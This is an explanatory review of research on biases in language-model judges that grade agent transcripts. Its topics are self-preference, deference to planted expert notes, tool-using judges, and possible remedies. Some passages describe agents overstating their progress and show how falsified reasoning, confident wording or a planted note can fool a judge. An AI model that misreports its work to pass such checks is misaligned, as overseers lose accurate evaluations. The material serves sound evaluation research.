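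One remedy is to make the judge collect evidence before it chooses. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source. It can't edit these notes later, and it must base its scores and then its ranking on them alone. This made verdicts and explanations much more stable than ordinary judging did when the researchers changed misleading labels but left the texts alone. The method can't help if the label has already influenced the notes, and the researchers tested it on summaries, which are far shorter than most transcripts.

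Developers can also train a judge on pairs of answers in which the worse one has the feature the judge tends to favor. Zhou and colleagues report that this reduced bias and largely preserved accuracy. But developers have to know about a bias to include it in the training data.

### When is a preference for one's own answers unfair?

*Self-preference* is a bias only if a model judge favours its own answers more than their quality justifies. A judge that picks its own answers over a rival's 70% of the time may have made no mistakes, if its answers are better in 70% of cases.

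Awuni and colleagues show that raw measures of a judge's bias toward its own model family can be misleading because they can reflect answer quality. They first compared each judge's support for answers from its own family with its support for answers from other families. Qwen appeared biased by 16 points and Yi appeared unbiased, but Qwen's answers were also the best and Yi's the worst. Across families, the gap in support had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

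They then compared how the judges rated the same answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of its support, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%. Yi therefore favored its own answers by 7.6 percentage points, but the weakness of those answers had hidden this preference. Qwen also favored its own answers by 7.6 points.

### Three ways to separate bias from quality

*Gold judgments* are scores from a more trusted source. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference by subtracting the gold score for a judge's own answer from the score the judge gave it. If the judge gives its answer 8 out of 10 and the gold score is 7, the one-point difference counts as self-preference. The method depends on accurate gold scores, but for open-ended questions these often come from other language models, which may have their own biases.

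Another method uses pairs of equally good answers, one by the judge and one by another model. An unbiased judge should choose its own answer half the time. Someone has to establish that the answers are equally good, and any difference they miss will look like bias. The result may also overstate how much the bias affects ordinary comparisons, where one answer is often clearly better and a slight preference wouldn't change the verdict.

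The third method addresses a problem the other two can miss. A judge that couldn't answer a question correctly may also fail to recognise a correct answer. If so, it will fairly often vote for its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell that the answer is wrong.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They take questions that the judge got wrong and measure how often it chooses its own wrong answer over a better one. Then they replace its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measure again, since only the difference between the two rates can be self-preference.

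Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave its own wrong answers on the exam benchmark MMLU 35.5% of its vote, only 0.3 points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers. The 35.5% alone would therefore overstate its favouritism.

The team reran four earlier studies with this control, making 37,448 comparisons in total. Only 51% of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant, and the measured self-preference fell by an average of 89.6%.

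Despite that average, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 10 to 20 points on tests of maths, code and general knowledge, although each figure comes from only 20 to 50 questions. More capable judges tended to keep more of their self-preference. Asking judges to reason before they chose had mixed effects and seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

The control ensures only that both wrong answers are worse than the same reference answer, so one could still be much more obviously wrong than the other. When the team used only cases where both models made the same mistake, the results were consistent but less precise. All the judge models were also fairly old.

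Newer studies still find self-preference. Casu and colleagues had six models rate their own and one another's answers to 150 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, then compared each model's ratings of its own answers with the ratings the other five gave those answers. Five of the six rated their own answers higher than the other models did, four of them significantly so, and the average effect was about 0.4 points. Gemma 4 showed the largest effect, at 0.8 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost none.

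In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Hiding the authors' names didn't prevent this, and revealing them reduced the effect slightly, by about 8%. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken it.

Neither study uses the control from Roytburg and colleagues. A model that wrongly identifies a treatment as correct will recommend it when acting as a doctor and approve it when judging, whoever wrote the answer. This probably explains some of the remaining gap.

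### Why a fair judge can still favour itself

Even if a judge shows no favouritism, its errors can still be a problem for an evaluator. For example, a judge might treat every author alike but wrongly pass 40% of bad answers to questions it can't answer itself, and 10% of bad answers to questions it can.

Now it grades two models that each fail 30% of the questions. One is the same model as the judge, so all its failures are on questions the judge can't answer. The other model has half its failures on those questions and half on questions the judge can answer. Their false passes are:

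- **Same model:** 0.30 × 40% = 12% of all answers.
- **Other model:** 0.15 × 40% + 0.15 × 10% = 7.5% of all answers.

The judge's own model gains an unearned lead of 4.5 points. Similarly, an agent that misreads the airline's fare rules will probably misread them again when it grades its own transcript, and a related model may make the same mistake.

### Should the judge come from another family?

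Choosing a judge from a different developer than the agent's is common advice, and the evidence supports it as a precaution but doesn't show that it eliminates bias.

In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges graded answers from other models in their own family, but never their own answers. All four families still received extra support from their own judge, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaging 6.7. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis didn't shrink the effect. For comparison, the median gap between adjacent models in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.1 points.

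Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because its wording is familiar. Such text was about twice as predictable to the judges, per word fragment, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. Labels may be a separate cause. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), telling a judge who wrote an answer can bias it for or against that answer.

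Using a judge from a different model family than the agent avoids the bias toward the judge's own family. But that judge may be less accurate, and a weak judge from another family could distort the scores more than a strong one from the same family. When the agents come from every major developer, any judge will share a family with at least one of them.

An evaluator can use a panel with one judge from each family. In a panel of four, each judge has a quarter of the vote, so Gemma's 8.4-point advantage would shrink to 2.1 and Llama's 3.4 to about 0.9. Gemma would still have an unfair lead of roughly 1.2 points over Llama. When comparing two agents, the evaluator can instead leave out judges from either agent's family.

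Using a panel of model judges doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* found that judges' ratings of a model's behaviour moved towards the model's description of itself, while people's ratings of the same behaviour did not.

Sometimes the choice of judge makes no difference to the ranking. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents in several languages, ranked nine agents in the same order with each of three judges and with human grades. Only two of its seven kinds of check used a judge, and the three judges agreed on 94% of the items in a test set. The choice of judge is more likely to affect the ranking in a benchmark that relies on a judge for every score.

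### What changes with transcripts?

The measurements above of order, length, formatting, tone and self-preference biases come from chat answers, exam questions and summaries. Applying them to agent transcripts is an inference, and it is stronger for some biases than for others.

The order in which runs are shown can't favour one over another when the judge grades each run separately. Tone may matter less in a transcript that is mostly tool calls and results. But a judge may be less certain about a 200-step run than about a short answer, which could make it more prone to bias.

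Self-preference is harder to isolate in transcripts. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agents, compares how often each judge criticises steps by agents from its own model family and from others. But fewer criticisms of its own family could mean the judge was lenient or those agents made fewer mistakes. A better test would hold the transcripts fixed and change the judge, as Awuni and colleagues did with answers.

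#### The agent's own account

An agent's stated reasoning can sway a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) took runs by web agents and rewrote only the reasoning, keeping the actions and the pages the agent saw the same. Reasoning that exaggerated progress, hid failures or redefined the goal made judges substantially more likely to call a run successful.

In Ana's case, the agent could search Saturday's flights and write "I have applied the Friday filter". The tool call contradicts that sentence, but a judge that relies on the commentary may pass the run. The researchers wrote the false reasoning themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents mislead judges this way. Agents do overstate their work without prompting, though, as Smyth and colleagues found with file reviews.

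Judges can also give too much weight to other people's accounts. Brown and colleagues found that a false note from a supposed expert could change a verdict.

An evaluator can remove the reasoning before the judge reads the transcript. But the agent's messages to the user may still contain the same false claims, and the judge can't check what the agent told Ana without them. The reasoning may also be the only place where an agent admits to taking a shortcut. A more careful evaluator judges each run with and without the reasoning, then has a person read the runs that get different verdicts.

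#### Longer runs and faulty tool calls

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of transcripts from the same task. One transcript was sound, and the other had a flaw, such as the agent claiming to have used a tool it never called, passing a wrong parameter, or repeating a failed call unchanged. The transcripts had 2 to 64 turns, and all three types of judge did much worse on long ones.

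This is mainly evidence of error. The researchers balanced the pairs for length and included flawed runs that looked as polished as the good ones, so a judge couldn't identify the better run by appearance.

The labels came from a panel of language models. Two people checked 291 pairs and agreed well with each other (kappa 0.71 to 0.86), but that figure doesn't measure how often they agreed with the panel. If the tested judges shared a bias with the panel, the benchmark could count that bias as accuracy.

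KC proposes a way to get labels without a panel. It starts with a correct transcript and damages it, so the original should be better by construction. There are nine alterations, shown here with examples from Ana's booking:

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Change an argument | The agent searches Saturday instead of Friday |
| Swap a tool | It calls the cancellation tool instead of the change tool |
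| Invent a tool | It calls a "seat guarantee" tool that doesn't exist |
| Remove a required argument | The booking call has no flight number |
| Add a meaningless argument | The search includes a made-up setting |
| Remove a step | The agent never looks up the fare rules |
| Corrupt a tool's result | The search returns a price of €600 instead of €60 |
| Stop early | The transcript ends before the booking |
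| Add repeated steps | The agent runs the same search five times |

KC defines these tests but reports no results for them. The published results cover only five alterations to written answers, such as changed numbers and repeated sentences, tested with one small judge in four languages. The judge preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%).

Of the nine transcript tests, only the one that repeats steps checks for a bias, a preference for longer runs. A judge that misses a wrong argument or an invented tool has made an error rather than shown a bias. The labels also need checking, because removing a redundant step can improve a run, and a corrupted result comes from the tool, so a good judge might not penalize the agent for it.

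An evaluator could turn most of these tests into bias tests by also varying the agent's style. If a judge catches the Saturday search when the agent's reasoning is plainly worded but misses it when the reasoning is confidently worded, the confident wording has changed the verdict.

### Are other kinds of judge less biased?

Most of the judges discussed so far are general-purpose models that write out a verdict, but Zhou and colleagues also tested models trained specifically to judge. Irrelevant changes reversed 24% to 42% of the correct verdicts from four models fine-tuned to write judgments, compared with 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Size may explain much of the gap, because the fine-tuned models were small and the rate was 27% for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of similar size.

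*Reward models*, which give each answer a score without any explanation, ranged from 11% to 27%. Statements of identity strongly affected some of them. Adding a statement of the author's race to the better answer reversed 55% of one reward model's correct verdicts. The statement may also have counted against the answer because it was out of place. Lukassen and colleagues checked for this in other kinds of judge by adding a neutral note that the author was a software engineer. Notes about race, gender or religion changed no more verdicts than the neutral note did.

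*Diffusion models* refine a whole block of text at once instead of writing one token at a time. Casu and colleagues compared three of them with three conventional models of similar ability. On average, irrelevant changes altered the diffusion judges' verdicts less often, but most of the difference came from the comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5. Without that pair, the difference was less than one point and could have been due to chance. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, which share an architecture, kept 87.9% and 87.7% of their verdicts. The practical advantage was speed, with DiffusionGemma running five to seven times faster.

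*Typed decision models* return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them. At the median, they cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models, and most gave nearly identical verdicts when run twice. They were somewhat more biased, with a median excess of 11.5 verdicts per 100 across all the tests, compared with 9.7 for the language models.

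The gap between models was much wider for some biases. Swapping the order of the answers changed 8 to 24 verdicts per 100, depending on the model. Claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed 26 or 27 verdicts per 100 for Perplexity Decider and Clef, but only 6 for Qwen3.8-27B, the base model for both.

A low probability is a useful warning that a judge's verdict may be unreliable. In most of the tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. An evaluator could therefore use a cheap judge for the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a stronger model. This would miss many of the errors caused by tone and citations, which changed even confident verdicts. The stronger model may also help less than expected, because the irrelevant changes tended to mislead both kinds of judge on the same answers.

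## Does letting the grader check the facts remove its bias?

A tool-using judge can check the message "your flight is confirmed" against the reservation system. If it finds no Friday booking, the confident wording, length and layout of the agent's messages should no longer affect its grade.

Tools make graders more accurate, but a grader can look up the right answer, write it down, and still give the opposite verdict because of a note in its prompt.

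### What do judges gain from tools?

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea with a judge that could map a software project, find the relevant files and read them. This judge agreed with a consensus of three experts about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for a judge without these abilities. It cost almost the same ($31 versus $30) but took about ten times as long. Giving the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts made it worse, as one mistake could lead to others, so the team left that component out.

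The best recent comparison comes from AJ-Bench, the test of judges on web research, file, database and office tasks. Shi and colleagues restored each environment to the state the agent left it in and let two of the judges inspect it with tools. GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 59% to 72%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64% to 77%, slightly above the best score of any judge without tools. The gains were largest on presentations (31 and 25 points) and smallest on databases (2 and 6 points), perhaps because a database transcript already contains many query results. Allowing more rounds of tool use helped, but allowing more reasoning didn't reliably help.

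Tools can also make a judge more likely to accept faulty work. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, asked a Qwen model to judge competition programs and, if it suspected a fault, to supply an input that breaks the program. Letting the model run code raised its success at breaking faulty programs from 16% to 41%, and further training raised it to 63%. But on two sets containing only faulty programs, the model before the further training accepted about 13% of them without tools and about 30% with them. A judge that rejects everything would get a perfect score on those sets, so part of the increase may come from the model rejecting fewer programs without good reason. The model may also have accepted some programs because they passed the few tests it ran.

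The judge needs access to the part of the environment that matters. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a judge working from screenshots agreed with people on 95 of 120 desktop tasks, while a program that read the application's internal state agreed on 113. In a screenshot, two words typed into one spreadsheet cell look much like two words in neighbouring cells. Selecting better evidence can also help. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports false-pass rates of 1% to 8% for a judge that uses the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, compared with at least 22% for two older judges. The new judge also used a newer model, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

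A judge sometimes needs evidence that doesn't exist yet. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey that shares its title with the original paper, describes judges that create this evidence by interacting with the environment. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) puts the judge inside the agent's simulated world, where it can ask the agent for a coffee and see whether the agent fetches one.

### Two hundred correct rows and a failing grade

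In one task that Brown and colleagues studied, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. A judge counted the new rows, checked that their ID numbers followed the existing ones, confirmed that two fields had the required values, and looked up some of the customers. Everything it checked was correct, and the judge passed the run with 99% confidence.

The researchers then gave the same model the same transcript and tools, but added a note to its prompt claiming that a domain expert had independently verified that the agent did not succeed. The judge ran the same checks and got the same results. It wrote that the database evidence was clear, tried to reconcile this with the expert's claim, and counted the rows again. Then it marked the run as a failure with 70% confidence, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

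The full experiment covered about 980 runs from five datasets: AJ-Bench's database, file and web research tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and SWE-bench Verified. Each of four judges graded each run three times without a note, and its majority verdict counted. The judge then graded the run three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict. The standard note was slightly milder than the one in the database example. It described a senior expert who had pre-screened the run and confidently determined either that the agent had left requirements unmet or that it had met them all.

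| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without note | Accuracy with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 71% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75% | 75% |

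The paper's headline figure, "up to 40%" of correct verdicts overturned, is close to Opus 4.7's overall rate. Rates on single datasets ranged from 3% (Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified) to 77% (Qwen on the database tasks, 36 of 47). Adding a note turned Opus from the most accurate judge into the least accurate. Sonnet was judging its own runs on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, so self-preference may explain some of its resistance there.

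### Which notes do the most damage?

A pass or fail is too coarse to compare small changes in wording, so here Sonnet 4.6 marked failed runs against the fixed lists of error types described earlier. The table shows how many types Sonnet marked as present only after seeing a note that named them all. The base wording varied between rows, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Feature | Share of remaining error types marked |
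|---|---|
| Assertion | States that the errors are present, 65%; asks the judge to check for them, 22% |
| Claimed source | Domain expert, 80%; reviewer, 69%; no source, 62%; automated checker, 54%; earlier model judge, 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely", 62%; "likely", 41%; "appearing to", 35%; "possibly", 22% |
| Placement | Judge's system prompt, 77%; user message after the transcript, 66%; one message within the transcript, 43% |

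A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as an irrelevant sentence of the same length, so the judge was reacting to the claims in other notes. It reacted more strongly when the claim came from an expert who sounded sure. Some of the extra errors the judge reported may have been real, since these runs had failed and the researchers had no trusted list of what went wrong in each.

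Notes alleging failure usually misled the judge more often than notes alleging success. On the database tasks, they led it to overturn 61% of correct passes, while notes alleging success led it to overturn 34% of correct fails. The corresponding rates were 50% and 18% on file tasks, 53% and 14% on web research, and 28% and 5% on Terminal-Bench. A likely reason is that a run fails if it misses a single requirement, so the judge needs only one doubtful point to fail a correct run but has to overlook a specific fault to pass a failed one. In one file-sorting task, the judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 21 files, but called some of the choices "debatable" and marked the requirement as unmet.

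SWE-bench Verified showed the opposite result, at 21% to 36%. Brown and colleagues suspect that the agents' own passing tests made it harder to argue that the agents had failed, and that the judges' training data may have included this well-known benchmark.

The Claude judges' correct verdicts were more likely to change in runs where they investigated for more turns, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. The correlations were negative for GPT-OSS (−0.27) and Qwen (−0.12). All four correlations are weak, and the researchers did not control the number of turns. Ambiguous runs may need more checking and also lead to verdicts that are easier to change. A judge may also keep checking because its findings contradict the note, as happened with the 200 rows.

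### Three ways to lose a correct verdict

Brown and colleagues sorted the overturned verdicts by comparing what each judge did with and without the note:

- *Over-trust:* the judge investigates properly and reaches the right conclusion, then sides with the note. The database migration is an example.
- *Invented support* (the paper calls it hallucination): the judge makes up a fact or a requirement. One task asked for three distinct, non-empty editing macros. The judge confirmed that they existed, then marked the agent down because two were not "meaningful", which nobody had asked for.
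- *Stopping early:* the judge skips the check that would have settled the matter. One agent had analysed 12 made-up employees instead of a company's 300,024. Without a note, the judge found this in 30 tool calls. Told that the work was complete, it stopped after 11 and gave the run 95 out of 100.

Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's overturned verdicts and 67% of Sonnet's. (The paper calls the Opus judge 4.6 in some places and 4.7 in others.) Across the two models, stopping early accounted for 11% and invented support for the rest. The open models' failures were spread more evenly across these three causes.

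A panel of three models did this sorting, and it seems to have overcounted invented support. Three people labelled 97 of the overturned verdicts without seeing the panel's answers. By majority vote, they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to stopping early and 9% to invented support. The panel chose invented support 26 times, compared with nine for the people. One panel member did no better than chance, and Opus by itself agreed with the people slightly more often than the panel did.

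### Do warnings help?

The researchers tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. A *guard instruction* added one line warning that any earlier review could be unreliable. *Cite evidence* made the judge list the task's requirements and give an observation for each. A *learned skill* was a page of advice drawn from the judge's past runs. A *sufficiency gate* was a second pass that overturned any failing verdict not based on a specific fault.

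| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% |
| Cite evidence | 16% | 19% |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% |
| Sufficiency gate | 16% | 29% |

The starting rate of 18% differs from the 11% in Sonnet's main results, so comparisons are safest within this table. The guard instruction and the learned skill were written with this kind of note in mind, so they would probably work less well against an unexpected kind.

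The guard instruction prevents more harmful changes to Sonnet's verdicts than helpful ones. Brown and colleagues stress that the remedies remove even more helpful changes than harmful ones, which is true of the guard instruction in percentage points (18 against 13). But Sonnet has about three correct verdicts for every wrong one, so a percentage point of harmful changes represents more verdicts. At these rates, over 1,000 runs, the note makes about 134 correct verdicts wrong and corrects 76 wrong ones. With the guard instruction, it makes 37 wrong and corrects 30, so the net loss falls from 58 correct verdicts to 7.

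The lost corrections had some value. When a note led the judge to correct a wrong verdict, the judge had run a useful new check in 33% of cases. In one case, it found an archived copy of a blocked web page, which proved the agent's claim false. In another 38% of cases, it reconsidered evidence it already had, and in the remaining 29% it simply adopted the note's verdict, which happened to be right.

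### How many verdicts would have changed anyway?

Three of the four judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, and a judge's verdict can change when it grades the same run again, even without a note. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduces this problem, but how much remains depends on how many runs were close calls. If a judge is right about a particular run in 70% of attempts, the majority will be wrong 22% of the time. If it is right in 95% of attempts, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

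The main experiment has no control for this. It needed a third set of verdicts, again without a note, to show how many correct majorities change by chance. Studies of other judges give a wide range:

- Smyth and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 classify 774 file reviews eight times each, and a single verdict differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time.
- In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero. Two verdicts on the same pair differed 6.4% of the time on average, with all the disagreement in ten of the pairs.
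- Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found that a plain rerun of GPT-4.1 changed the outcome on 21.2% of 500 prompts, though the overall score moved by only about a point.

These judges had no tools, so none of the figures can simply be subtracted from Brown's.

The paper's appendix has a better substitute, a weak note from someone who had "only skimmed" the run and thought the agent might not have finished. It overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the confident expert's note. Random changes should be equally common with either note, so they can't explain the 18-point difference. The result is less certain for Sonnet, because the weak note overturned 7% of its correct verdicts and chance could therefore account for much of the 11% overturned by the expert's note.

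*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) accounted better for random variation, though its judges had no tools. It repeated each judgment 100 times at each of four temperatures, with and without a random low score from a supposed earlier review. Seven of the eight judges gave lower marks when they saw the low score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

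Another weakness is that each benchmark's own program decided which verdicts were correct, and about half of the runs came from SWE-bench Verified, which is known to have faulty tests. Some of the "overturned" verdicts on that benchmark may have been wrong to begin with.

### When should a judge defer?

Brown's notes always contradicted the judge, so they were right only when the judge was wrong, which was 24% to 29% of the time. Few real experts are wrong that often, and it is rational for a judge to defer somewhat to a reviewer who is usually right.

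The counts in the main results allow a rough estimate. Suppose a reviewer is right in a share *q* of runs, regardless of whether the judge is right, and notes that agree with the judge change nothing. For Opus, the notes would then break 287 × (1 − *q*) correct verdicts and repair 150 × *q* wrong ones. These are equal when

*q* = 287 / (287 + 150) ≈ 66%.

The break-even point is 62% for GPT-OSS, 57% for Qwen and 49% for Sonnet. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, Opus's accuracy would rise from 76% to about 87%. Copying the reviewer every time would give 90%, so even Opus, the most deferential of the four judges, would defer too little.

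This estimate probably overstates how much the notes help. Reviewers and judges tend to struggle with the same runs, so reviewers can correct fewer of the judges' mistakes. Some of the corrections also happened by chance, and chance changes are likely to be common among verdicts the judge got wrong.

The guard instruction's warning also does more harm than good when the reviewer is reliable. At the rates in the remedies table, notes that are right 90% of the time would add about 55 correct verdicts per 1,000 runs without the guard instruction and about 24 with it.

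How far to defer should depend on the strength of the judge's own evidence. Say the reviewer is right 90% of the time and the judge has made a check that is right 99% of the time. If they disagree, and their errors are independent, the chance that the reviewer is right is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%.

If the judge's evidence is right only 60% of the time, the chance is 86%. With the database migration, it was reasonable for the judge to look again, since an expert might have noticed something, but excessive to fail the run after finding no fault the second time.

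The judges don't seem to hold firmer when correctness is easy to check, as Brown and colleagues suggest they would. Opus gave up 37% of its correct verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, where code can be tested, and 36% on web research, where the evidence is looser. Across all four judges, the rates were 22% on SWE-bench Verified and 21% on web research.

### What should one grader tell the next?

The airline might have a cheap judge screen every run and send doubtful ones to a stronger judge. Including the first verdict could let more failed runs through, because it may influence the second judge. In the earlier example, two judges both passed only 4% of failed runs because their errors were independent. If seeing the first judge's pass leads the second to pass a quarter of the runs it would otherwise have failed, that figure doubles to 8%.

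The airline can avoid this by having the second judge record its verdict before seeing the first judge's. Software can then compare the two and send disagreements to a person. If the airline knows from past runs with trusted labels how reliable each judge is on that kind of task, it can also weigh the two verdicts with the formula above, instead of relying on a judge that weighs them badly.

Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise advise leaving earlier scores out of the prompt. Adding a warning did not reliably help in their tests. When GPT-4.1 classified marketing messages, showing it a wrong earlier label made it switch 10% of its correct answers to that label, and a warning cut this to 4%. When it scored a summary from 0 to 5, the same kind of warning did not reduce the effect of an earlier score.

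If the first grader notices something useful, it can pass that on as a question, such as "does the return flight still exist?" In Brown's experiment, asking the judge to check for errors had about a third of the effect of telling it there were errors. Opinions can also reach a judge through the transcript, for example if one agent writes that another has reviewed and approved its work. A message in the transcript still had more than half the effect of one in the system prompt.

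Human reviewers need the same precaution. In *MultiVerse* (2026), human raters assessed 100 conversations with a simulated user, and a second reviewer checked each assessment after seeing the first rater's judgment. This can catch slips, but their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

To test its own judge, the airline could have it grade a few hundred runs with trusted labels four times each: twice without a note, once with a note claiming the run succeeded, and once with a note claiming it failed. The two verdicts without a note would show how often the verdict changes by chance. Comparing them with the other two would show how often a note makes a correct verdict wrong or a wrong one correct.
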